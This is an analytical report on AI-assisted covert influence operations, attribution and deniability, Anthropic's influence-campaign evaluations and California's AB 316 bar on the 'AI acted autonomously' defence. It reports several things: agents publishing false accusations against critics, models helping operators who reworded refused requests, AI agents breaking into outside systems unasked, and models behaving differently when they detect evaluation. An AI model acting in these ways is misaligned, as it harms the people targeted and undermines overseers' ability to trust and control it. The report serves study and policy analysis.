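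An elaborate hoax is possible but unlikely. The hoaxer would have had to know about an obscure campaign against Takaichi in advance, or run it, and also submit months of tedious paperwork in the hope that OpenAI noticed. Exaggeration by a real participant is much more plausible, and would make the numbers unreliable without undermining the link to the police.

OpenAI also has its own interests. It competes with Chinese developers and says it advances its mission by building "democratic AI". In the June report, it investigated campaigns against data centres, which its business needs, and against OpenAI itself, since related accounts on X had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) points out that the data-centre campaign used true facts. Americans who sincerely object to their electricity bills could find it harder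 to be heard if people associate their complaint with China.

However, OpenAI also published details that make the threat look less dramatic. It reported the tiny view counts, admitted which claims it could not confirm, and placed the June campaigns in the lowest of six impact categories. A company trying to inflate the threat would probably have left some of this out. OpenAI's interests give more reason to question which cases it publicises than to suspect it of inventing them.

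Other accounts of OpenAI's February findings add less support than their number suggests. OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026) classes the case as an incident in which harm occurred, but it relies on news coverage of OpenAI's report. Its title also refers to "officials", whereas OpenAI described only one individual "associated with" law enforcement. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which supports the dissidents, applies OpenAI's figures of thousands of fake accounts and 300 foreign platforms to a single province, although OpenAI gave them for the operations more broadly.

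Independent researchers could resolve much of the doubt if OpenAI let them read the status reports in confidence. They could judge whether the documents look like genuine police paperwork and whether the user described events before they became public. Comparing developers' records would also help, since people running a campaign may use several models. Anthropic published cases from its own records in September 2026, but each company can see only its own customers' activity.

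## Influence operations for hire that run on AI models

The user whom OpenAI exposed in February 2026 mostly used ChatGPT for clerical work. Ten months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) had described a commercial service that left many of its posting decisions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The report calls this business "influence-as-a-service" because it ran covert campaigns for paying clients.

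The service ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook, each with its own politics. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in the persona's language. The operator's software kept a file on each persona and its past activity to keep the persona in character. The Internet Research Agency had needed hundreds of staff to do this work.

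Anthropic never identified the clients, so they did not have to deny involvement. The Hacker News (2025) reports at least four campaigns with messages, some of which praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticized European regulation, or supported politicians in Kenya. Anthropic thought the messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state. The content alone is weak evidence of who the clients were, because a politician's allies or donors might pay for praise without the politician's knowledge.

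Claude's decisions were also fairly small. People had already set the political aims, so a client could hardly blame the software for the whole campaign, though the client could truthfully deny having seen or approved any particular comment.

According to Anthropic, the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure may measure how active the personas were more than how many people responded to them. None of the content went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred long-term contact.

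### The Breakout Scale

Researchers need a way to compare the reach of such campaigns without knowing what their sponsors hoped to achieve. In 2020 Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed six categories that they can assign from public evidence as soon as they find an operation:

- One: it stays in one community on one platform.
- Two: it spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
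- Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Four: mainstream media amplify it.
- Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Six: it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. It is also of little use for measuring harassment, because a stream of threats to one dissident could stay in Category One even if it drove the person offline. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for those that do not need wide exposure.

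### Five operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how much the people behind such operations can differ.

| Operation | Who ran it | Who stood to benefit | How far the evidence reached | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | The sitting prime minister, in at least one request | The company | Two |
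| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, an advertising agency in France | Unknown clients, perhaps with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda | The agency | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | The Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024 | That person | Three |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | People working in or for three propaganda institutions | The Iranian state | The institutions | Three |
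| Impersonation and propaganda aimed at Iranians | A group that included at least four employees of opposition media | The MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | The media staff, but not an order from the leadership | Two |

The ratings are rough, so the difference between Categories Two and Three in this table does not mean much. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts involved. By Nimmo's definition, that looks more like Category Two.

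### Companies with paying clients

BBS advertised its platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and voter profiles based on census data and millions of voter records for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The company also used Claude to produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations.

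Claude was used mainly to build this system, which could then manage the accounts and rewrite news articles with little help. People chose the targets and set the number of artificial views for each. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The views would have helped the prime minister, but it is not clear from the request who made it or who paid. The company was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, so it may have wanted to impress a possible customer. Anthropic found no evidence that it won the contract, and nothing in the published findings shows that the prime minister knew about the platform.

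According to the platform's dashboard, the platform generated millions of views and likes for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and a company selling influence has a reason to inflate them.

The French agency, LKM, ran a more automated business. Its system used Claude to write articles for the fake news sites and rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, in a fixed format that software could publish directly. It produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Around 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

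LKM sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. This makes the client harder to identify, because an observer cannot infer a single interest from the content. Anthropic's best lead on the client was the Democratic Republic of Congo. The sites published 318 articles about the country, which typically supported its government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but it is less than 4% of the total. The early followers are better evidence of a link to Congo, because most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first few weeks had ties to the country. But Anthropic could not confirm who commissioned the articles and found no evidence that any government directed them.

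In another case, one person in Kenya used Claude to turn supplied talking points into batches of exactly 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic thought the political work was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but could not identify the organisation responsible. It rated the operation Category One.

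The shop advertisements matter for deniability because a marketer who already sells fake enthusiasm for retail brands can take on a politician as one more customer, and payments to a marketing business look ordinary. Anthropic found that in two of its nine cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its normal business. It writes that such services give "plausible deniability to the ultimate commissioners", which would also describe many of the contractors that states used before language models existed.

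### Campaigns that need very few people

The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, using 29 Claude accounts and a program named "fake_news_3.py". Each run of the program asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 runs. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance.

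Anthropic describes this system as semi-autonomous. The operator designed it and chose its themes, so Claude decided the details of each story but not whom to attack. The stories targeted the Awami League's opponents, including rival parties and student protest leaders. They were meant for the League's rural supporters, many of whom could not read well.

The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", and so could not credibly deny knowing that the stories were false. But Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work, and a supporter with some programming skill would not have needed the party's help. Some of the stories also suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no evidence of state involvement. Investigators of a larger operation might reasonably ask who was paying the staff, but one person with a few scripts costs so little that the work may have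 no sponsor.

The operation linked to the MEK used something much closer to an AI agent as defined at the start of this report. Several people shared a Claude-based agent called Viktor, whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One user also added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data". With these instructions, Viktor could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

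Viktor also impersonated a real activist on instructions from one of its users. It read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once. The group also analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

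The Breakout Scale seems least adequate for this case. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, partly because the material spread through the group's own media. But the group also sorted people inside Iran by political alignment and arrest history, and a leak of those records could endanger them even if nobody else saw the propaganda.

The evidence that the operation was centrally directed is mixed. At least four of the people involved worked for official media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the MEK's political front. They mentioned a committee that approved their work, referred often to the MEK's leaders, and repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". However, the users did not share accounts or visibly coordinate. Anthropic considered central direction likely but could not verify it.

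The shared memory helps explain how both things could be true. People who draw on the same file can follow the same line without meeting or even knowing about each other. In an ordinary organisation, a manager would have to pass the instructions to each person, and any of them could later describe the conversation. But the file is also a written record of the instructions, and it could be very damaging if investigators obtained it and could show who wrote each part.

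### Cases that reached a government

The Iranian users were much easier to trace because they worked in or for the institutions that benefited. One account belonged to someone working for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry. Another served a propaganda office that ran its campaigns from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third was connected to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what they did. Some of their documents had official branding, and public sources confirmed several of the roles.

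The people running these campaigns used Claude more for planning and writing than for running accounts. Claude produced operating manuals, lists of targets and propaganda in six languages, and people then distributed the material. In Mashhad, dozens of activists did this. The aim was to hide the state's authorship by making official messages look like the work of foreign writers, independent news sources or ordinary citizens. One user wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director". During the 2026 war, one of the campaigns also attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND.

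Iran could still deny a link to any particular post, but that denial becomes hard to believe once investigators connect the planning to a ministry's own organisation.

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, supplied the local station Radio Lengo Songo with pro-Russian material that looked like the work of local journalists. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the reported successor to Prigozhin's influence business. Researchers from the project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommended which staff to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

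A campaign for the United Arab Emirates is harder to judge. One person used Claude to run a persona called "Deadshot", whose standing instruction file described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The work included about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic links the operation to Emirati officials with high confidence and calls it "UAE-directed".

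Much of the published evidence for that link is that the file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. This suggests a link, but an ambitious consultant might address a report to a minister who had never asked for it. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it has not released. Its account of the results is also partly inconsistent. In a summary of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in the case study it describes testimony written for two speakers and says it cannot confirm that any of it reached its intended audience.

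### Why attribution stops at the contractor

A developer's records contain whatever its customers type, so they are good evidence of what an operator did but reveal the client only if the operator mentions it. The Iranian users named their institutions because they were writing official documents. LKM had no particular reason to tell Claude who was paying for an article about Congolese minerals. The agreement and the payment would be in emails, phone calls or bank records, which Anthropic cannot see.

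The client can deny its link to the contractor, as the Kremlin did with Prigozhin. If that fails, it can deny having asked for anything improper. AI may strengthen both denials by leaving fewer people who could contradict them.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose n people know who the client is, and each independently has a probability p of revealing it. The probability that at least one of them does so is

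1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2% and 50 people know the secret, the client has about a 64% chance of being exposed. If only two people know, the chance is about 4%.

These figures are invented, and they probably exaggerate the benefit of replacing staff with software. AI most easily replaces writers and commenters, who often do not know who the client is. Some of the Internet Research Agency's writers in Ghana, for example, did not. If only five of the 50 staff knew, the chance of exposure was already only about 10%, so cutting the number to two lowers it by much less. The most dangerous witness is the person who negotiates with the client, and nothing in these cases suggests that AI has replaced that person.

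A writer who knows nothing about the client can still describe the office, identify a manager or keep copies of instructions, any of which may lead an investigator toward the client. The Bangladeshi operator had no staff who could do this. If such an operator also avoided commercial models, investigators would have no developer's record to use instead.

The lack of a proven link between a campaign and its beneficiary doesn't always mean the link was hidden. Anthropic found no evidence that the Awami League or the Congolese government gave orders, which is consistent with either well-hidden involvement or none. Accusing beneficiaries based on the content alone would be unfair to the innocent ones, and would make it easy to frame an opponent by running a clumsy campaign in the opponent's favour.

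### What current models do when asked to run a campaign

Anthropic's system cards, which report the results of its safety tests, include a test of whether a model can run an influence operation from beginning to end. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarises the test, the model gets tools for posting on a simulated social network, where it has to cope with moderation and people who argue back. The two scenarios are discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting and finding and inflaming divisions in a society.

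Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in this way in spring 2026, and the model refused both tasks from the start. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, which had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This version shows roughly what the model could do if its safeguards failed. It met 59.5% of the 70 success criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the other, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for the earlier Opus 4.6. It still needed a person to direct most of the steps, and it was poor at managing networks of personas and coordinating their posts.

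In July, Anthropic reported results from an updated test of Claude Opus 5. The released model again refused, and the helpful-only version remained "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". More capable models have appeared since. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Mythos 5.2, released in November, the most powerful model in the world. The July finding about capability could therefore already be out of date, while the refusals depend on training that Anthropic has an interest in maintaining.

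Claude refuses to run a campaign in the test, yet Claude models helped with nine real ones. Part of the explanation is that the request in the test is openly forbidden, while real operators mostly asked for parts of a campaign. A request to shorten an article or build a dashboard can look harmless without the rest of the plan. Claude refused some of BBS's requests, including after recognising one dossier as political defamation, but the company softened its wording and carried on. The operations in the September report also ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the newer Fable or Mythos models.

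The same difference explains why a model that cannot run a campaign by itself can still do most of the work in one. In the 2025 case, the operator's software kept track of the personas, so Claude only had to decide what each should do next. The test measures how much a model can do without such support, so it is a better guide to whether a person could hand over a campaign entirely than to how many staff a competent operator could replace with a model.

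Refusals may also depend on how people reach the model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. The Bangladeshi operator's program used that interface. Operators can also use a model to build tools for influence operations, but the evidence on refusals there is only comparative. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models.

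Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. These audits covered the model's general behaviour, not influence operations in particular, but a simulated social network is fairly easy to recognise as a simulation. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes what the model does.

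### Swarms of personas and their audiences

A common fear is that these systems will grow into swarms, large groups of AI personas that coordinate with one another with little human direction. In 2025, Anthropic expected semi-autonomous social media bot networks to become more common as AI agents improved. DiResta argued in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, though it remains uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion.

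The September cases support the claim about quantity. One agency published thousands of articles in 20 languages, and one person managed hundreds of fake influencers. But Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement.

That finding is biased because Anthropic often bans the accounts before a campaign has had time to find an audience. Anthropic also cannot see what happens to the material once it leaves Claude, and a campaign that blends in well is less likely to appear in the report. Still, LKM had been publishing since 2025 and had achieved little. Plenty of text was available online before AI made it easier to produce, and publishing faster does not bring readers to a new website that has none.

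The operations with the widest reach used outlets that already had an audience. Radio Lengo Songo's daily broadcasts put the Central African operation in Category Four, the highest rating in the report. Four other users worked on material for Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik. One employee prepared captions and scripts for live television, and at least some of them went on air. The measured effect of a single item could still be small, as with a Telegram post that matched Claude's text and had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

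However, AI personas can attract viewers of their own. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels that used invented AI commentators or deepfakes of real experts to discuss world affairs. Some viewers subscribed and asked the commentators questions, even though most of the YouTube videos were labeled as containing altered or synthetic material. One persona appeared on 154 channels and became well known enough to inspire a meme.

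Much of the commentary was factual, but hostility to the West and support for China were recurring themes. Sadek and Turner, who work for the research company Graphika, could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network. They thought some of the channels might exist only to make money from views. That is a good explanation for videos about gold prices and geopolitics, but a state that had paid for a few of them could also use it to deny involvement.

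## California's bar on the defence that an AI acted autonomously

Companies have rarely argued in court that their software was responsible for its own actions. The best-known case that came close was a dispute over two Air Canada tickets. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip.

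In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot (Rivers, 2024). Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. People often quote the "separate legal entity" line as Air Canada's own, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that the airline never explained.

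Moffatt still had to prove that Air Canada had been careless. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada also produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any such evidence would have hurt its case. If MJ Rathbun's operator ever came before a court, the court could reason similarly, because the operator published the soul document but not the transcripts.

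### What the statute bars and what it leaves

California has since written a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316 passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted".

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the company that trained the model, the operator of the AI agent, and anyone who adapted the model in between. The rule governs private lawsuits and does not affect the responsibility of states under international law, which depends on the control tests from the Nicaragua case.

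All other defences remain available. A defendant may present evidence about whether their conduct led to the harm (causation) and whether they could have expected it (foreseeability). They may also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which lets a court reduce the defendant's share of the damages.

An earlier version of the bill did not list the defences that would remain available. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would shut out arguments about foreseeability and risk imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) rejected the complaint about strict liability, saying that the bill did not change the basis for liability. An amendment of 2 September 2025 then added the list of remaining defences.

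The amendment makes the rule fairer but harder to apply. An operator may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may bring evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and these arguments can be nearly the same. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the final text, says the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. One plausible reading is that the agent's choice cannot by itself break the link between the operator and the harm, as a stranger's independent act sometimes can, but the operator could still show that a careful person would not have expected the harm. Courts will have to decide whether this reading is correct.

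The wording on comparative fault probably also prevents a California jury from giving the software a share of the blame, as Joo's participants did with the AI called Tony. An AI is not legally a person and probably not an "entity" either. The jury could still assign a share to the developer, or to a stranger who tampered with the agent.

The four denials therefore remain mostly available. An operator can still deny that the agent was theirs, say they did not know what it was doing, blame someone who steered it, or even testify that they never asked for the attack. But they cannot argue that the agent's independence alone clears them.

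No defendant appears to have won with this defence before California barred it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no successful example and cited Moffatt as a failed attempt. The privacy committee thought the defence was unlikely to succeed even without the bar. Companies facing claims over AI had instead relied on free speech, on the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's posts, or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof. The new law does not affect any of these arguments.

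The bar's main benefit may be to spare plaintiffs a long argument. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop. But no ruling applying the new section has become widely known in its first eleven months. The San José class action over Grok could be an early test, since several images in the case date from the first days of January 2026.

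### Rules outside California

Few other places seem to have an equivalent, although Moffatt's case suggests that a court can reach much the same result without one. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would go further in some respects. According to the National Law Review, it would apply product liability standards to AI developers, make deployers liable for harmful misuse, and let victims sue in federal court.

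Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals more with hacking than with liability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. Its only mention of AI agents is in that instruction, which covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose.

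The order creates no new offence and gives victims no right to sue. An operator whose agent broke into a critic's email to find embarrassing material could become a priority for prosecutors, but one whose agent only wrote abuse would not. The order refers to people who use AI to gain illegal access, but does not specify what should happen when an agent does so unasked.

### A vague goal and a false accusation

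Suppose Ana runs a small software company in California. She tells an AI agent to "build up our reputation and deal with criticism", and lets it publish without her approval. The agent finds a bad review of her product by Ben and publishes a post falsely claiming that a competitor paid him for it. Ben loses work because of the post, and Ana first hears about it from his lawyer.

Ben could argue that Ana was negligent. He would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was a substantial factor in causing him harm. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, so Ana's good intentions do not help her. AB 316 also prevents her from arguing in her defence that the agent came up with the accusation on its own.

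She could still show that the agent had worked for months without trouble, or that its developer had advertised careful fact-checking. Ben could reply that the MJ Rathbun attack had been in the news. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, expects negligence claims against users to become easier as the dangers of AI agents become common knowledge. If so, each publicised incident makes it a little harder for later operators to say they didn't foresee the harm.

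However, a court would probably treat Ben's claim as defamation whatever he called it, because he is complaining about a false statement that damaged his reputation. The California analyses classify defamation differently. The privacy committee lists it among intentional wrongs and asks how such claims can work when an AI is the source. The analysis of the final text gives it as an example of a claim based on negligence.

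In American defamation law, the standard of fault depends on the target. A private person generally has to show at least that the publisher was careless about the truth. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, whether or not the publisher acted out of spite.

Ana therefore faces some risk of liability if Ben is a private person, because letting software publish unread claims about named people looks careless. If he is a well-known critic, he will probably lose, because Ana never saw the accusation and so had no view on whether it was true. The agent's transcript might make it obvious that the agent invented the payment, but AB 316 does not treat the transcript's contents as something Ana knew. Leaving the post up after Ben complained would look bad, but courts mostly consider what a publisher believed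 when publishing.

A criminal case would be harder still, because AB 316 does not apply to prosecutions and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The federal cyberstalking law, which James Florence admitted breaking, requires at least two acts, so a single post is not enough. It also requires an intent to harm, harass or intimidate the victim, or to put them under surveillance for such a purpose. Even if the agent had attacked Ben every day for a month, Ana would not be guilty, because she had no such intent.

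Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, concludes that a user's criminal liability is "essentially unchanged by the involvement of AI". A person who uses AI to harass someone is as guilty as if they had written the messages themselves. If an offence requires intent, a user who never meant to harass anyone is still not guilty of it.

The outcomes change if Ana knew more about the agent, or wanted something worse from it.

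| Ana's state of mind | Defamation, if Ben is a private person | Defamation, if Ben is a public figure | Federal cyberstalking |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expected ordinary publicity | Ben has a fair chance | Ben probably loses | No offence |
| She knew the agent had invented accusations before | Ben has a strong claim | Ben may win | Probably no offence |
| She wanted Ben attacked and kept the goal vague | Ben has a strong claim | Depends on whether she expected lies | Possibly an offence, if the attacks were repeated |

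The version in which Ana wanted the attack matters most for deniability. Her vague phrasing doesn't reduce her guilt, which depends on what she wanted. But the best evidence of what someone wanted is often what they said, and Ana said only "deal with criticism". A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as a message to a friend or a history of searching for Ben's name, because without it this version may look the same as the one in which she didn't want an attack.

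### Recklessness, wilful blindness and innocent agents

Some offences require only recklessness, not intent. A person is reckless if they know about a substantial risk and take it anyway. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough to punish someone for threats of violence. An operator who knows that an agent has threatened people and lets it continue might therefore be guilty, although Counterman had sent the messages himself.

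Just Security illustrates recklessness with a case about dogs. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs in an apartment building. The dogs threatened people or other animals or got out of control about 30 times, and Knoller ignored advice to muzzle them. The dogs eventually killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The trial judge thought this charge required her to have known that a death was highly probable, but the California Supreme Court held that she only had to be aware that she was endangering someone's life. Knoller had not set the dogs on the neighbour, but that was no defence to a charge based on recklessness.

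Few AI agents are as dangerous as Knoller's dogs, and few operators receive as many warnings as she did. Prosecutors may also hesitate to bring charges. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" against the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. An operator who switches off approvals and stops paying attention is in a similar position to that driver. However, the driver's job was to watch the road, and it is not clear that the owner of an AI agent has a similar duty.

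Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, an American court can treat someone as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately took steps to avoid confirming it. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", but this would count as wilful blindness only if the operator already suspected that the agent was attacking people, and nothing they published suggests that. An operator may also stop reading messages out of boredom.

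Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose. An operator who refuses to look at what an agent is sending may therefore count as knowing that it is harassing someone, yet lack the intent that the cyberstalking law requires. The blindness must also be the defendant's own doing. John Poindexter said he kept the diversion of money to the contras from Reagan without being asked to. If so, Reagan was not wilfully blind to it.

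The innocent-agent doctrine covers people who commit a crime through someone who is unaware of what they are doing. Krook gives the old English case of Saunders and Archer as an example. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Although his wife had given the child the apple, the court convicted Saunders of murder because she did not know about the poison.

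An AI agent has no guilty mind in law, so an operator who orders it to harass someone is in much the same position as Saunders. A court might not need the doctrine of innocent agency, since it could treat the software as a tool, like the apple, rather than as an innocent agent, like the wife. The doctrine only attributes an act to a person who already has guilty intent, so it cannot supply intent to an operator who had none.

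The doctrine is more useful when an AI agent hires people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. An agent might hire one person to photograph a critic's street and another to deliver leaflets there, without telling either why. Under English law, a person can be guilty of assisting an offence only if they know its essential facts, so these workers would probably be innocent.

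### Whether a gap remains

Krook argues that existing criminal law leaves the kind of "responsibility gap" that HIIG warned about. If an AI agent commits a crime that nobody asked for, the software cannot be guilty, the user did not intend the crime, and the developer did not foresee it. Krook works through five scenarios, mostly under English law, and considers the user, the AI agent, the developer and any hired workers in each. Of these 20 outcomes, the only one with clear guilt is that of a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, or whether they were negligent. In the other nine, the party is not liable.

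This count overstates the gap because five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which is not liable in any scenario and, in Krook's view, should not be. Krook also uses the attack on Scott Shambaugh as an example of an AI agent acting by itself, but the evidence does not establish that it did. The attack fits Krook's scenario about an unidentified user at least as well.

The remaining gap is partly deliberate. Criminal law normally spares people who neither intended harm nor knowingly risked it, and someone whose AI agent does something unforeseeable has a good claim to that protection. A victim may still win compensation in a civil case, which requires less proof and often less fault. The case where Ana wanted the attacks is more troubling. She has already broken the law if they amount to harassment, so a new offence would help only if it were easier to prove.

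Krook proposes strict liability for users when a danger is common knowledge. One model is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable without proof of fault. For an AI agent, liability might depend on whether the user knew the agent was dangerous. Prosecutors or victims would not have to show what the user wanted. But Krook admits that foreseeability would still matter, because a user may have no reason to think an agent is dangerous until it misbehaves.

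Krook also considers making it a crime to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, but acknowledges that this could apply to legitimate researchers. Such a law would not have applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, whose published instructions contained no such trick.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that existing law and technical controls are sufficient, provided developers keep improving how well models follow human values. They use the law on human agents to identify what could go wrong, but would not punish or reward software as though it were a person. Part of their solution relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another. AI agents often work through APIs, and the company that runs an API can limit what an agent does with it.

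Desai and Riedl's answer is most convincing for purchases. A pizza company can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas because the order looks wrong. But a defamatory blog post looks like any other post, so the website would have to judge whether it was true, and an operator with their own website can avoid that check. For harassment, then, the answer depends more on the model refusing.

The privacy committee also thought existing principles were enough for now, since plaintiffs in AI cases had been able to point to a human decision. But it expected that AI would eventually do things that its owner did not want and that nobody could trace to a design choice. It asked whether owners would then claim that the software had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes claim about employees.

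For companies, that question could extend to criminal law. Since 1909, American courts have been able to convict a company for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Just Security expects companies to become more likely to face similar liability for their AI agents. A company whose agent smeared a critic would then have difficulty arguing that it gained nothing from the attack. But the 1909 rule assigns an employee's guilt to the employer, and an AI agent has no guilt to assign. Unless courts change the rule, prosecutors would still have to find a person at the company who wanted the harm.

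OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems in 2026, seemingly without being asked to. OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. These inquiries concern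 the companies' precautions, so they do not depend on whether anyone intended the break-ins. Intent would matter a great deal under the main American computer-crime law, which generally requires intentional or knowing access.

### When nobody can find the defendant

OpenAI and Anthropic were easy to question because they had identified themselves. Most harassment is much closer to Krook's scenario, in which the user is unidentified. Without a name or a chat log, a victim cannot tell whether the agent followed its instructions or departed from them, and has nobody to sue in either case.

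The victim might turn to the developer, which AB 316 also covers. But they would have to work out whose model the agent used and prove that the company had been careless. Krook points out that carelessness is hard to prove without the logs, because the user might have deliberately got around the model's safeguards.

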